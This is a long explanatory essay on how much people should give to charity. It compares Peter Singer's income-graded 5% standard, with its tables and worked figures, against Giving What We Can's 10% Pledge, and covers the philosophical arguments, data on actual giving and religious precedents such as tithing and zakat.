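# How Much Should We Give? The 5% Standard and the 10% Pledge in Effective Altruism

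## Why propose a percentage at all?

A giving standard is a share of income that a religion, a movement or a writer asks people of given means to donate. Two standards are prominent in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how they can help others the most, and then try to do it. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer proposes the 5% standard, under which financially comfortable people give roughly 5% of their income, less well-off people give a smaller share, and the very rich give a much larger one. The organisation Giving What We Can invites people to take the 10% Pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities until they retire.

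Singer is best known for arguing that affluent people ought to give away far more than 5% of their income. Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, has defended that argument in print. Neither thinks that giving 5% or 10% is all that morality requires, so their reasons for proposing these percentages need explaining.

### Singer's argument

In November 1971 about nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, were short of food, shelter and medical care. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had so far given about £65 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, used the emergency to argue that the ordinary reaction of people in rich countries, which was to give little or nothing, was indefensible. The argument is short:

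1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they are hungry, homeless or without medical treatment.
2. If people can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", they ought to do it.
3. People in affluent countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving to relief organisations, and much of what they would give up (new clothes that nobody needs for warmth, say) is of no comparable importance.
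4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong for them not to.

Singer illustrates the principle in step 2 with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Someone walking past could wade in and save the child, but would get their clothes muddy. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by must do it, and the principle plausibly explains why, since the clothes matter very little and the child's death matters a great deal.

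The principle has a strong version, given above, and a moderate one. Under the strong version, a loss excuses the passer-by only if it is about as serious as the harm. Singer counts doing something wrong in itself as such a loss, so a reader who thinks theft is wrong in itself need not conclude that one should steal for famine relief. The moderate version asks people to prevent only *very* bad things, and excuses them if helping would mean sacrificing anything "morally significant". Singer thought the strong version correct, but offered the moderate one to show that even a principle nobody could sensibly deny would transform life in rich countries.

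In a later postscript, Singer conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that a reader can insist that being fashionably dressed *is* morally significant without being obviously irrational, in which case the moderate version requires very little. Singer still thought that most people, if caught off guard, would admit to spending a good deal on things that don't matter by their own standards. But he now called the moderate version too weak, so his argument rests mostly on the strong one.

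Two familiar excuses also fail if the principle is right. The first is distance. A refugee ten thousand miles away is harder to picture than a neighbour's child, but relief workers on the spot can direct aid to either, and Singer sees no reason why distance should matter in itself. The second is that millions of other people could help. Singer imagines more bystanders around the pond, all doing nothing, and asks whether the child now has a weaker claim on any of them. Some former donors make a similar excuse. When the American charity monitor Give.org surveyed people who had stopped donating, 59% of those with household incomes above $70,000 agreed that others with significantly more money should give instead of them.

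The most natural argument for a fixed contribution is a cleverer form of the appeal to numbers. Suppose that £5 from everyone in comfortable circumstances would meet the whole need. Nobody has a reason to give more than others in the same position, so, the argument goes, nobody has to give more than £5. Singer answers that this draws an unconditional conclusion from a hypothetical premise. £5 would be enough if everyone gave it, but not everyone does, so someone who gives more will prevent more suffering than someone who stops at £5.

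### Where the giving would stop

A single rescue from a pond requires little sacrifice, but the demand to help can recur. In *Global poverty and the demands of morality*, Ord (2014) points out that a person who has made one donation could make another, and faces the same choice as before between accepting a fairly small loss and allowing something very bad to happen.

Current prices make the problem concrete. GiveWell is an American organisation that looks for the charities which save or improve lives most cheaply. The estimates in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, which it last updated in September 2025, are averages for the grants it directed from 2022 to 2024:

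| Programme | Cost per person or item | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child for a year | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $146 per infant | $4,500 |
| Nets to prevent malaria | $6 per net | $5,500 |

The two columns differ so much because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it, so a donor has to pay for many nets to prevent one death. In an account of its methods, GiveWell (2021, revised November 2025) says such estimates are often highly uncertain, and it rounds the cost of saving a life up to the nearest $500 to avoid overstating its precision.

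A single person with $60,000 a year after tax could save a life, on these estimates, by giving $5,500, which would leave $54,500. Giving another $5,500 would save a second life and leave $49,000. If the first $5,500 wouldn't have bought the donor anything comparable in importance to a child's life, it is hard to believe the second would, and the same reasoning applies to each further donation. After giving away half, this person would have saved about five lives that year and would live on $30,000, which by Ord's figures (from around 2011) still put a single American among the richest 2% of people in the world.

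Singer says that on the strong version of his principle, giving stops at the level of marginal utility, where giving more would cause the donor and the donor's dependents as much suffering as it would relieve. That would leave the donor very near the material circumstances of a refugee. Ord reads the principle as slightly less demanding, applying only where the harm is much worse than the sacrifice. There are also practical limits. People need presentable clothes to keep the well-paid jobs that fund their donations, and they work badly when they are exhausted. Singer even allows that a country giving away 40% of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it gave less in total than it would have at 25%. But these practical limits apply only because exceeding them would reduce the total help given, and none of them comes into play anywhere near 1% or 2% of income.

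Giving could also stop because the need ran out, and Singer accepts that nobody has to give more than the problem can absorb. That point is some way off. GiveWell (2026) puts the deaths of young children in low- and middle-income countries at more than four million a year, most of them preventable. It expects to make over $1 billion in grants in 2026, and *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* (2026) says the organisation could probably use more than it now plans to spend in 2027. As donations increase, saving a life costs more, because charities fund the best opportunities first. In GiveWell's hypothetical example, nets save a life for $5,000 in the areas with the most malaria and for $8,000 in the next areas. Someone who accepted the argument at $5,000 would find it hard to reject at $8,000.

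### Consequentialism and the demandingness objection

Singer's argument does not depend on utilitarianism, though he is a utilitarian and readers sometimes confuse the two. Consequentialism is the view that acts or rules should be judged by the goodness of their results. In utilitarianism, its best-known form, the results that count are happiness and suffering. A utilitarian must do whatever produces the best balance of the two, whether by relieving misery or by adding to the pleasures of people who are already doing well. Singer's principle is narrower, and one can accept it while rejecting consequentialism entirely. As Ord notes, it covers only preventing bad things, so paying for other people's concerts can remain optional.

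The principle is as demanding as utilitarianism. The demandingness objection says that a moral view is mistaken if it requires too much sacrifice. Ord separates three versions of it. One is that nobody could psychologically bring themselves to meet the demand. Ord replies that some people do give away very large shares of their money, and that people can sign a standing order at the bank in a moment of moral clarity, after which cancelling it takes more effort than continuing.

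Others say that the demand is too high to be believable. Ord replies with a rule that demands even more. An innocent man framed for murder may not kill the arresting officer, even if that is the only way to escape execution. If morality can require a person to die, Ord argues, it could also require someone to give up half their income. The comparison will not persuade everyone, since that rule forbids killing, and many who raise the objection think that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. Ord's other reply is stronger. Anyone who rejects Singer's principle has to say that it is sometimes permissible to let others suffer great harms for the sake of incomparably small benefits to oneself.

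The remaining objection is that people who hear so high a demand give less than they otherwise would. Ord concedes that this may well be true. Even if it is, the demand could still be correct, though announcing it would be a poor way to raise money. Ord suggests that a more achievable public standard, such as a tenth of income, might do better.

### What people give

Ordinary giving falls far short of Singer's ideal and well short of 5%. Giving USA's latest annual estimate, *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026), attributes $394.2 billion of the US total to living individuals. That is 1.7% of disposable income, according to Give.org's *Wise Giving Wednesday* (2026), down from 2.4% in 2000 and 2005.

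Worldwide the share is lower. *Donor Insights*, from the British charity Charities Aid Foundation (CAF), puts the 2025 average at 1% of income, based on answers from more than 60,000 people in 105 countries. Africans gave the most (1.6%) and Europeans the least (0.6%). Civil Society's *UK drops to 75th most generous country in CAF rankings* (2026) reports 0.7% for the UK and 2.8% for Nigeria, the most generous country. CAF includes money that people give directly to someone in need, while Giving USA counts only gifts to American charities, so their figures aren't exactly comparable, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

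Little of this money goes where Singer would send it. International causes received about $33 billion, or 5%, of the American total. If individuals divide their gifts in the same way as American donors as a whole, they give less than 0.1% of their disposable income to help people abroad. So a giving standard can change both how much people give and where they give it. For someone who already gives 2% to a local school, changing where the money goes might well matter more.

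### Tithe and zakat

Religions set percentages for giving long before philosophers did. The Hebrew Bible tells the Israelites to give a tenth of their produce to the Levites, who had no land of their own, and Deuteronomy sets aside a tithe for the poor every third year. Rabbis later extended the idea from crops to money, though they disagreed about whether giving a tenth of income was binding law or pious custom. The Talmud also says that nobody should give away more than a fifth, in case they become poor themselves. Christian churches adopted the tithe and made it compulsory in medieval Europe. Today it is mostly voluntary, and much of it pays for clergy and buildings.

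Zakat, the obligatory alms of Islam, is usually 2.5% of wealth rather than of income. It applies to assets such as savings, gold and trading stock that a Muslim has held above a minimum amount for a lunar year. Someone with $40,000 in savings owes $1,000, which is 5% of income for a person who earns $20,000 and 0.5% for one who earns $200,000. The Quran also names the groups who may receive zakat, beginning with the poor.

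Some Christian teachings set no such limits. Singer quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a man has "in superabundance" belongs by natural right to the poor. Ord adds the fourth-century bishop Basil of Caesarea, who called a man a thief if he could clothe the naked and did not. So Christians have long used a tenth as a standard for regular giving while also holding a much stricter view of what the rich owe.

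### An ideal for a few or a norm for many

In 1972, Singer asked where moralists who want the best result should draw the line between what they require of people and what they merely praise. He called this an empirical question, "although a very difficult one", and leaned towards asking for more. He wrote that a proposal to give away half will naturally sound absurd in a society that thinks a wealthy man most generous for giving 5% to famine relief, but that expectations can change. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009, revised 2019), he set out both to confront readers with a very demanding standard and, separately, to step back from it and ask what will really change the way they act. The figure he came to recommend in public was close to the 5% he had once used as an example of low expectations.

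Whether a norm that many people can follow does more good than an ideal that only a few adopt depends partly on how many people follow each. Suppose that everyone earns the same, and that an appeal to give half of one's income persuades one person in a hundred. Ten in a hundred would have to follow a 5% norm to give as much. If everyone would have given 1.7% anyway, which is the American average, about fifteen would have to follow it to add as much to what charities receive, because a larger share of a 5% gift would have been given anyway. For a 10% norm the number is about six. Singer's argument doesn't establish whether the real figures are above or below these thresholds. They depend on how people respond to being asked, whether they keep giving, and what they would have done otherwise.

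## What does Singer's 5% standard ask, and how was it set?

In the last chapter of *The Life You Can Save*, Singer presents the 5% standard as a public standard, meaning a level of giving to advocate and to use when praising or blaming people. How he chose the number is a separate question from whether it is acceptable to recommend less than one believes people owe.

Singer's 5% standard is shorthand for the Giving Scale, a table of rates that rise with income. He has published three versions since 2006. Under the latest, most people would give much less than 5%.

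### From a tithe on the rich to a scale for the top half

Singer published the first version in *What should a billionaire give* (2006), an essay he wrote for The New York Times Magazine soon after the investor Warren Buffett pledged $37 billion to charity. He began with the richest 0.01% of American taxpayers, 14,400 people with an average income of $12,775,000, and supposed that they could give away a third of their income "without much hardship" (quoted in Daily Kos, 2006). His rates for lower incomes, listed in the blog post *How much should you give* (2006), were 25% for the rest of the top 0.1%, 20% for the rest of the top 0.5%, 15% for the rest of the top 1%, and 10% for the rest of the top tenth.

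These gifts would have come to $404 billion a year. A United Nations task force had estimated the extra aid needed to meet the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty by 2015, at $48 billion for 2006 and $74 billion for 2015. Rich Americans alone could have covered that several times over. The scheme excluded the other 90% of taxpayers. The abstract of the reprinted essay, *What Should a Billionaire Give-and What Should You?* (Singer, 2011), still described the scheme as a sliding tithe for the top tenth.

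In the book's first edition, in 2009, Singer extended his proposal to everyone else. He suggested 1% for people earning up to $105,000, 5% from there to $148,000 and 10% above that, rising in steps to a third for the very rich. The World, an American radio programme, reported his example of someone earning $50,000 who starts by giving $500 a year. According to The Nation's *Lifestyles of the Rich and Generous?*, the top tenth would give $471 billion under this scale, and the 1% from everyone below them would bring the total to $510 billion.

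So nine-tenths of taxpayers would have contributed about $39 billion, or 8% of the money. Singer included them mostly to get more people involved. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in March 2009, he said he had become persuaded over the years that many more people needed to take part, and that helping the world's poor had to become part of the general culture.

The 2019 edition changed the thresholds again:

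| Rate | 2006 essay | 2009 book | 2019 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nobody | Up to $105,000 | $40,000 to $81,000 |
| 5% | Nobody | $105,000 to $148,000 | $81,000 to $140,000 |
| 10% | Top tenth, below the top 1% | From $148,000 | $140,000 to $320,000 |
| Highest rate | A third | A third | Half, above $53 million |

Between 2009 and 2019, Singer lowered the starting point of the 5% band by $24,000, from the threshold for the top tenth of taxpayers to the threshold for the top quarter. He had previously asked people in the bottom half to give 1%. In 2019 he no longer set a share for them, but he still encouraged them to give something and work up to 1% if they could.

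The 2019 standard was stricter for someone earning $100,000, whose recommended gift rose from $1,000 to $1,760. But it was more lenient for someone earning $147,000, an example from The Nation, whose recommended gift fell from $7,350 in 2009 to $4,460 in 2019. The gift fell because of a technical change in how the rates apply, and that change matters more than any of the thresholds.

### How much a person would give

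In the 2019 appendix, Singer first assigns each income bracket a single rate, then notices that a raise can leave a donor with less money. Someone who earns $139,000 and gives 5% donates $6,950 and keeps $132,050. A $1,000 raise moves this person into the 10% bracket, where they donate $14,000 and keep only $126,000. Singer solves this as income taxes do, by applying each rate only to the income within its bracket.

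That removes the penalty for earning more but makes the standard much less demanding. The person earning $140,000 now gives $3,760 instead of $14,000. Singer did not raise the rates to compensate.

| Slice of income | Rate on that slice | Total gift at the top of the band | Share of whole income |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $81,000 | 1% | $810 | 1.0% |
| $81,000 to $140,000 | 5% | $3,760 | 2.7% |
| $140,000 to $320,000 | 10% | $21,760 | 6.8% |
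| $320,000 to $480,000 | 15% | $45,760 | 9.5% |
| $480,000 to $2 million | 20% | $349,760 | 17.5% |
| $2 million to $11 million | 25% | $2.6 million | 23.6% |
| $11 million to $53 million | 33.3% | $16.6 million | 31.3% |
| Above $53 million | 50% | No upper limit | Rises towards 50% |

The scale starts at an income of $40,000. Income here means adjusted gross income, the American tax term for income before tax but after certain deductions, such as payments into retirement accounts. Someone with an income of $100,000 would give 1% of the first $81,000 ($810) and 5% of the remaining $19,000 ($950). The total is $1,760, or 1.8% of their income.

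Under the 5% standard, the share of total income a person gives reaches 5% only at an income of about $204,800. The top 5% of taxpayers began at $198,000 in Singer's figures, so fewer than one American taxpayer in twenty would give 5% or more. People earning from $140,000 to $198,000, whose incomes the appendix describes as "comfortable rather than rich", would give between 2.7% and 4.8%. "Roughly 5%" therefore fairly describes only the upper end of the group it is meant for.

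The overall share of income given reaches 10% at an income of about $502,400, which is inside the top 1%. The philosopher Amy Berg (2024) describes Singer's organisation as asking for an income-relative rate lower than 10%, which is accurate for about 99% of taxpayers but not for the highest earners. Someone with an income of $5 million would give about $1.1 million, or 22%.

A flat 10% would therefore cost nearly everyone more. Someone earning $50,000 would give $5,000 instead of $500, and someone earning $100,000 would give $10,000 instead of $1,760. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Singer's rates cover only gifts to fight extreme poverty. A person might meet them and also support a local hospital or an animal charity.

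*Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, a 2023 article in defence of sliding scales, compares a school secretary in New York who takes home $40,000 a year with a surgeon who takes home $300,000. A tenth of the secretary's pay is $333 a month, in a city where, according to the article, the median rent of a one-bedroom flat is about $2,700. The surgeon could give a tenth, spend $60,000 on basic living costs and still have $210,000 left. On Singer's Giving Scale, the secretary would give $400 a year and the surgeon $19,760. (The scale is meant for income before tax, on which both would give somewhat more.) The scale is far easier on the secretary than a flat tenth, which is the main argument for having one.

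### Where the $618 billion comes from

Singer calculates that if everyone in the top half of American taxpayers followed the 2019 scale, they would give $618 billion a year. That is about 57% more than the $394 billion that living Americans gave to all causes in 2025.

For each income band, Singer works out what a person on the band's average income would give, then multiplies that by the number of tax returns in the band, using 2016 figures. For example, there were 21.1 million returns between $81,000 and $140,000, with an average income of $105,078. A person on that income would give $2,014, so the whole band would give $42.6 billion. The total for all eight bands is $617.9 billion.

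The same figures show how much a flat 10% would raise from the same people:

| Income | Tax returns | Giving Scale | Flat 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 to $140,000 | 63.4 million | $63 billion | $425 billion |
| $140,000 to $480,000 | 12.7 million | $144 billion | $273 billion |
| Above $480,000 | 1.4 million | $411 billion | $200 billion |
| Total | 77.5 million | $618 billion | $898 billion |

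Singer's chapter attributes $48 billion to people earning less than $140,000 and $556 billion to those above them, but these figures don't add up to the $618 billion total. The rows of the appendix table give about $63 billion and $555 billion. The table's lowest band also contains 42 million returns, when it should contain a quarter of all taxpayers, or about 35 million. Correcting this would lower the total by about $3 billion, which doesn't affect the argument.

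Two-thirds of the money would come from the top 1%. The 1,409 taxpayers with incomes above $53 million would together give $88 billion, more than the 63 million taxpayers in the two lowest bands would give. The total therefore depends heavily on whether very rich people would give a quarter, a third or half of their income. Former President Bill Clinton and others thought Singer's rates for the wealthy were unrealistic. Singer replies that what counts as unrealistic varies a great deal between times and places, and that nobody can know how much people would give until someone tries to change the culture of giving.

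He then extends the calculation to affluent people worldwide. If the United States provides a third of the total, they would give about $1.8 trillion, which he reduces to $1.3 trillion because incomes in many other rich countries are more equal. Lifting almost everyone out of extreme poverty would cost much less. *The Economist* had estimated about $65 billion a year. Singer thought that too optimistic and doubled it to $130 billion, or $130 a year from each of the roughly one billion people he counts as affluent.

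If everyone followed Singer's scale, it would raise ten times what he thought was required, so at least on that assumption, the need did not determine the rates. The surplus could go towards the UN's other development goals and research into which kinds of aid work.

### Why 5%?

Singer says we should advocate "the level of giving that will raise the largest possible total". If we ask for too little, some people will give less than they would have been willing to. He fears that asking for too much will put people off, and might even make some of them wonder why they bother trying to live ethically.

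Applying this criterion requires knowing how many people would respond to each possible request and how much they would give, and Singer estimates neither. If 5% is the right level, asking for 4% would raise less in total because the extra donors would not make up for the smaller gifts, and asking for 6% would raise less because the larger gifts would not make up for the lost donors.

The book's direct evidence comes from one line of research, in which Jen Shang and Rachel Croson found that callers to American public radio stations gave more when they heard about a large gift from someone else, though only within limits. This fits Singer's view that asking for more helps only up to a point. But choosing the size of a single gift to a radio station is very different from deciding what share of income to give every year, and the finding doesn't show that the point is 5% or any other figure.

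Singer also cites a survey from 2000 in which Americans earning less than $20,000 gave 4.6% of their income to charity, a higher share than any other group below $300,000. This suggests that people can give close to 5% even on a low income, though it doesn't show how many would start giving that much because a philosopher recommended it.

The $618 billion figure also doesn't show which rate is best, because it assumes that everyone complies. On that assumption, a higher rate always raises more. A flat 10% from the same taxpayers would bring in $898 billion, and a flat 20% would bring in twice that. But Singer prefers a low rate because not everyone will comply.

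The appendix is a series of judgements about how much people in each income bracket could give without hardship. People with more than $53 million a year could give half and still meet every reasonable desire. For those on $198,000 or more, a tithe "can hardly be too demanding". For those on $81,000, the rate is "only a modest 5%". These judgements seem sensible to me, since it is hard to see what an American on $200,000 would suffer by giving away $9,760. But the level that causes no hardship could easily differ from the level that raises the most money, and the book conflates the two.

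In 2009, Singer told an audience at the Carnegie Council that the rates were "somewhat arbitrary" and that he had calculated them with an eye to how much they would raise if most people followed them. In July 2024, a reader asked Singer how he had chosen the percentages, during an online question session that Toby hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Singer answered many other questions but ran out of time before he got to that one.

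### What The Life You Can Save did with the scale

Singer launched a website alongside the 2009 book and asked readers to pledge on it to meet the standard. More than 1,700 did so in about three weeks. The site grew into an organisation, also called The Life You Can Save, which recommends charities that work on extreme poverty and raises money for them.

The organisation built a calculator that suggested a gift based on income. For incomes in the middle of the range, an earlier version suggested higher percentages than the 2019 scale. *The X Factor in the Good Person Equation*, a chapter of advice on doing good, reports that it suggested 2.1% at $60,000 and 4.6% at $100,000. The 2019 scale has 1% and 1.8% at those incomes.

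The Life You Can Save's *Take the Pledge* describes its suggested amounts as designed to have a "barely noticeable impact" on the donor's standard of living. Giving What We Can's *How much money should we donate to charity* lists this pledge beside promises of 1%, as a way to give what you won't miss. This is a third way of choosing a number, and it is more cautious than Singer's, since the suggested amount that raises the most money may well be one that donors notice.

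The 2019 edition closes by urging readers to take the pledge, but the organisation has since removed the pledge from its site's menus. Jessica La Mesa, its co-chief executive, cited only internal business reasons. The organisation kept the page online for anyone with the link because some supporters had asked for the calculator.

La Mesa mentioned the removal in a reply to Vasco Grilo, a donor in the effective altruism movement who had criticised the 1% rate as too low. Grilo gave the example of a single New Yorker who earns $40,000 and keeps about $31,300 after tax. That after-tax income is higher than what 95% of the world's people earn, and about 31 times the most that a person in extreme poverty consumes. One per cent of it is 86 cents a day, well under half the price of a McDonald's hamburger. Grilo accepted that the best amount to ask for is an empirical question, and did not claim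 to know the answer.

La Mesa answered that an organisation like hers exists to influence as many people as possible to give to the charities it recommends, not to set the most ambitious standard. Many donors need persuading to send any money abroad, and they care about other causes too. She argued that small, achievable goals help people form a habit, and that meeting a first goal makes a larger one feel possible. She also pointed out that Singer's underlying argument is as ambitious as anyone's.

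The weak point in this defence is the phrase "as many people as possible". Grilo asked whether the aim was to maximise the number of donors, the amount they gave, or the amount raised per dollar the organisation spent. The last two would favour larger donors and bolder requests, since fifty people who each give $10,000 raise as much as a thousand who each give $500. La Mesa replied that the organisation pursues both approaches, with different groups of donors.

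Other readers doubted that income alone could determine how much someone should give. One thought $40,000 might not be a living wage in New York. Another, in Finland, earned too little for the calculator's 1% band but believed they could give 25% without undue hardship. Fixed dollar thresholds also become outdated, because as wages rise with prices, people move into higher bands without becoming richer.

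The Life You Can Save's *2025 Annual Report* comes closer to answering Grilo's question. It gives the organisation's main goal as net impact, meaning the money raised for its recommended charities minus its own operating costs. In 2025 the organisation raised $24.1 million and spent $2.6 million. Its managers write that they would far rather raise $90 million at a cost of $10 million than $100 at a cost of $1. This goal is close to Singer's largest-total criterion, but it subtracts the organisation's costs, and the number of donors matters only as a means to it. The plans for 2026 include more help for people who want to make larger gifts. The report mentions neither a pledge nor a percentage of income.

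The Life You Can Save's website now directs visitors mainly to charities. The menu on its page *The Drowning Child Thought Experiment*, updated in September 2026, offers a list of recommended charities, ways to give and a donation button. Anyone who finds the old pledge page can still enter an income and get a figure from the calculator, but the organisation no longer promotes the 5% standard as a public promise.

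Singer has publicly taken the 10% Pledge, which is run by Giving What We Can. In *The Life You Can Save vs 10% pledge*, satelliteprocess, a newcomer with a first pay cheque, asked why effective altruism had two schemes when Singer seemed to be involved in both. Grace, Giving What We Can's head of marketing, explained that the schemes belong to separate charities and added that Singer has mentioned giving much more than 10%.

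## What does the 10% pledge ask, and why ten?

Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can with his wife, Bernadette Young, who was training as a doctor, and William MacAskill, a fellow philosopher. By the time Ord launched the society at Balliol College, Oxford, in November 2009, he had persuaded Singer and Thomas Pogge, another philosopher who writes about global poverty, to take its pledge.

Ord intended to give far more than 10%. He earned £33,000 a year, according to *Oxford academic promises £1m to charity*, a report in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell. He planned to live on £20,000 and give away £10,000 a year, aiming to donate £1 million before he retired. He calculated that this would save 500,000 years of healthy life, or one year for every £2. That estimate now looks very optimistic, because even if each child saved lived another 70 healthy years, the cheapest programme in GiveWell's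 current table would cost about $50 per year of life.

Ord's interest in global poverty began with a student essay. In 2006 he decided to set up an organisation, after people told him they wanted to join him in giving. In a talk that Giving What We Can (2019) excerpted for its tenth anniversary, he recalled that many people found the idea interesting but doubted anyone would do it. The society launched with 23 members, and Ord was soon sending out pledge forms from his dining table.

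### From poverty to any cause

The original pledge was only about poverty. Members declared that they could do a lot of good in the developing world with part of their income, and that they could live well enough on the rest. They then promised at least a tenth of their earnings to the organisations that could use it best. Giving What We Can rewrote the purpose of the money twice in 2014:

| Period | What the money should do |
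|---|---|
| 2009 to early 2014 | "fight poverty in the developing world" |
| During 2014 | "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" |
| Since about the end of 2014 | "improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come" |

The first change let members give to charities that save lives without making anyone richer, and to work whose benefits take a long time to appear. Members could also support efforts to prevent global catastrophes if they thought this was the best way to help people in poor countries. The second change removed the restriction to poor countries, and animals now counted among the "others".

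Michelle Hutchinson (2014), in *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, described the second change to the pledge to the effective altruism movement before the organisation adopted it. Singer and MacAskill were about to publish books on effective altruism, and she worried that as the term spread it would get watered down until it no longer changed what people did. A single concrete minimum, the same for everyone, might prevent that. The existing pledge couldn't serve as the minimum, because a member who came to think that fighting factory farming did more good would have had to leave, even if they gave as much as before.

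Hutchinson also said the organisation didn't want to offer separate pledges for separate causes because hardly anyone had taken up an earlier second pledge, and it had confused people. That pledge, Give More Tomorrow, was for people who wanted to start giving after a pay rise or a first job.

Some readers objected strongly. Gregory argued that almost everyone who takes morality seriously approves of helping the very poor, while animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes have much weaker common-sense support. He feared that poverty would become a façade, kept up by people who privately thought other causes far more important. Another commenter on *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* noticed that several people who promised to join under the new wording didn't expect to change their behaviour. Signing them up would make them feel included but raise little extra money.

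Gregory was partly right about the organisation's focus. Hutchinson had said it would keep evaluating only poverty charities, but it now recommends charities in several causes. In 2025, according to Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income*, 48% of pledge donations went to global health and wellbeing, 14% to reducing catastrophic risks, 12% to animal welfare and 26% to other causes. The original cause still gets the largest share, but more than half of the money now goes elsewhere. Nobody knows how many people would have joined if the pledge had stayed as it was.

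### What a member promises now

The pledge has always had a 10% minimum. Income normally means gross pay from a job or self-employment, according to Giving What We Can's *Is the income Pledge based on pre-tax income or post-tax income?*. Members whose donations are not tax-deductible may use their after-tax income. Someone who earns $60,000 and keeps $47,000 after tax would then give $4,700 rather than $6,000. The organisation tells members to follow the spirit of the pledge when a simple rule gives odd results.

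Pay is a poor measure of what some rich people can afford. An earlier version of the rules, quoted in *What should income mean in pledging?* (2017), left out investment income, so a person with a large portfolio and a small salary could meet the pledge with a small gift. Since late 2023, members have been able to include a share of their wealth in the pledge, and Giving What We Can suggests 2.5%. Members who choose this option give the greater of their income share and their wealth share.

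Giving What We Can's *What is “wealth” and how can I include it in my pledge?* works through two cases. A member with an income of $50,000 and wealth of $400,000 would give $10,000, because 2.5% of their wealth is more than 10% of their income. If their wealth were $100,000, they would give $5,000, which is 10% of their income. The wealth share is larger for anyone who owns more than four times their annual income. Houses and retirement accounts count as wealth, but pensions that can't be sold do not. So a person who earns $60,000 and owns a $600,000 house outright would give $15,000, a quarter of their pay. Many homeowners would find that hard, which may be why the wealth share is optional.

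People without an income don't have to give anything. Giving What We Can's *How do I calculate my pledge if I’m a student?* explains that students, by custom, give 1% of their spending money, which includes rent and food but not tuition. A student who lives on $15,000 a year would give $150, then give the full 10% after starting work. The unemployed follow the same custom. Giving What We Can's *How do I calculate my pledge if I’m unemployed?* adds that people who pledged a share of their wealth normally keep giving it while out of work and after they retire. For everyone else, retirement completes the pledge. Members can skip a year and make it up later. According to *5 things you’ve got wrong about the Giving What We Can*, some Americans save up their donations and give every two or three years, because a single large gift brings a bigger tax benefit.

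Members promise to support the organisations that they believe can do the most to improve others' lives, but there is no list of approved charities. *Clarifying the Giving What We Can pledge* allows lobbying groups and charities that have not yet registered. The wording is stricter than it sounds because, as Hutchinson pointed out, most donors think that their charity is effective, but a pledger has to believe that it is the *most* effective. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to the local opera because they love opera has broken the pledge, unless they sincerely believe that opera does more good than anything else.

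Giving What We Can has two other pledges for individuals. Under the Trial Pledge, people choose any share of income from 1% upwards and any period from six months to five years. Under the Further Pledge, which follows Ord's own practice, members set an allowance they can live well on and give away everything above it until they retire. With an allowance of $40,000, a person with $50,000 after tax would give $10,000, or 20%, while a person with $200,000 would give $160,000, or 80%. The Further Pledge is much closer than the 10% pledge to what Singer argued for in 1972, and very few people take it.

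Unlike Singer's Giving Scale, the 10% Pledge asks for the same percentage at every income. When satelliteprocess asked about the difference, Giving What We Can replied that people disagree widely about how much they can or should give, and that each person should decide. It mentioned people on low incomes who had taken the 10% Pledge and much better-paid people who had tried giving 1% or 5%.

### The reasons for ten

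Giving What We Can's *Why is the 🔸10% Pledge 10%?* describes a tenth of income as a balance between a serious response to serious problems and an amount most people in wealthy countries can afford. By the organisation's figures, $65,000 a year after tax puts a person in the richest 1% of the world. After giving away a tenth, that person would have $58,500 and still be in the richest 2%. The page also mentions the long history of the tithe and stresses that 10% is a minimum.

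The pledge also asks for much more than most people give. Giving What We Can puts the average in high-income countries at 2% of income. *Why Ten Percent?* (Berg, 2023) quotes a 2022 interview with *The Atlantic* in which MacAskill said that people who agree to give 1% would probably have given that much anyway, whereas 10% is achievable and makes a real difference. He also liked that ten is a round number. But he said, "In a sense it's a totally arbitrary number," and he saw no principled reason to choose 10% over 9% or 11%, or to stop anywhere until people are doing almost everything they can.

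MacAskill's remark about 1% is a weaker objection to the lowest band of Singer's scale than it may seem, because Singer's 1% goes only to fighting extreme poverty, and Americans give far less than that to help people abroad.

A standard that is affordable and well above what people already give could be 7%, 12% or perhaps 15%. Within that range, ten stands out because it is easy to remember and people have heard of tithing. The number is arbitrary in much the same way as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour. It would be hard to justify 70 over 69, but 20 and 200 would both be bad choices.

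### Strict about where, lax about how much

Berg, who teaches at Oberlin College, thinks there is a bigger problem than the choice between nine and ten percent. Effective altruists tell people to give where their money will do the most good, and criticise those who don't. Yet most of them treat giving a tenth of income as enough to belong to the movement, even though giving 20% would do about twice as much good. Berg considers six possible justifications for this asymmetry between effectiveness and altruism.

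Berg responds to the suggestion that effectiveness has a natural standard, the best charity, while any amount of giving short of everything is arbitrary. She argues that effectiveness is less clear-cut than this, since effective altruists disagree about how to compare people with animals, or the present with the far future, and even GiveWell lists four top charities rather than one. The breakdown of pledge donations supports her argument. The right amount to give is also clearer than it looks, at least for the many effective altruists who are utilitarians and so accept Singer's stopping point, the level of marginal utility.

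A more practical defence is that a movement which asks for too much will put people off. Berg finds too little evidence to settle whether it would. The philosopher Ben Sachs argues instead that people who accept a strict demand will fall only a little short of it. Berg doubts this too, because Sachs's main evidence comes from experiments in which people cheated slightly on a test for tiny sums, which is very different from keeping a lifelong promise.

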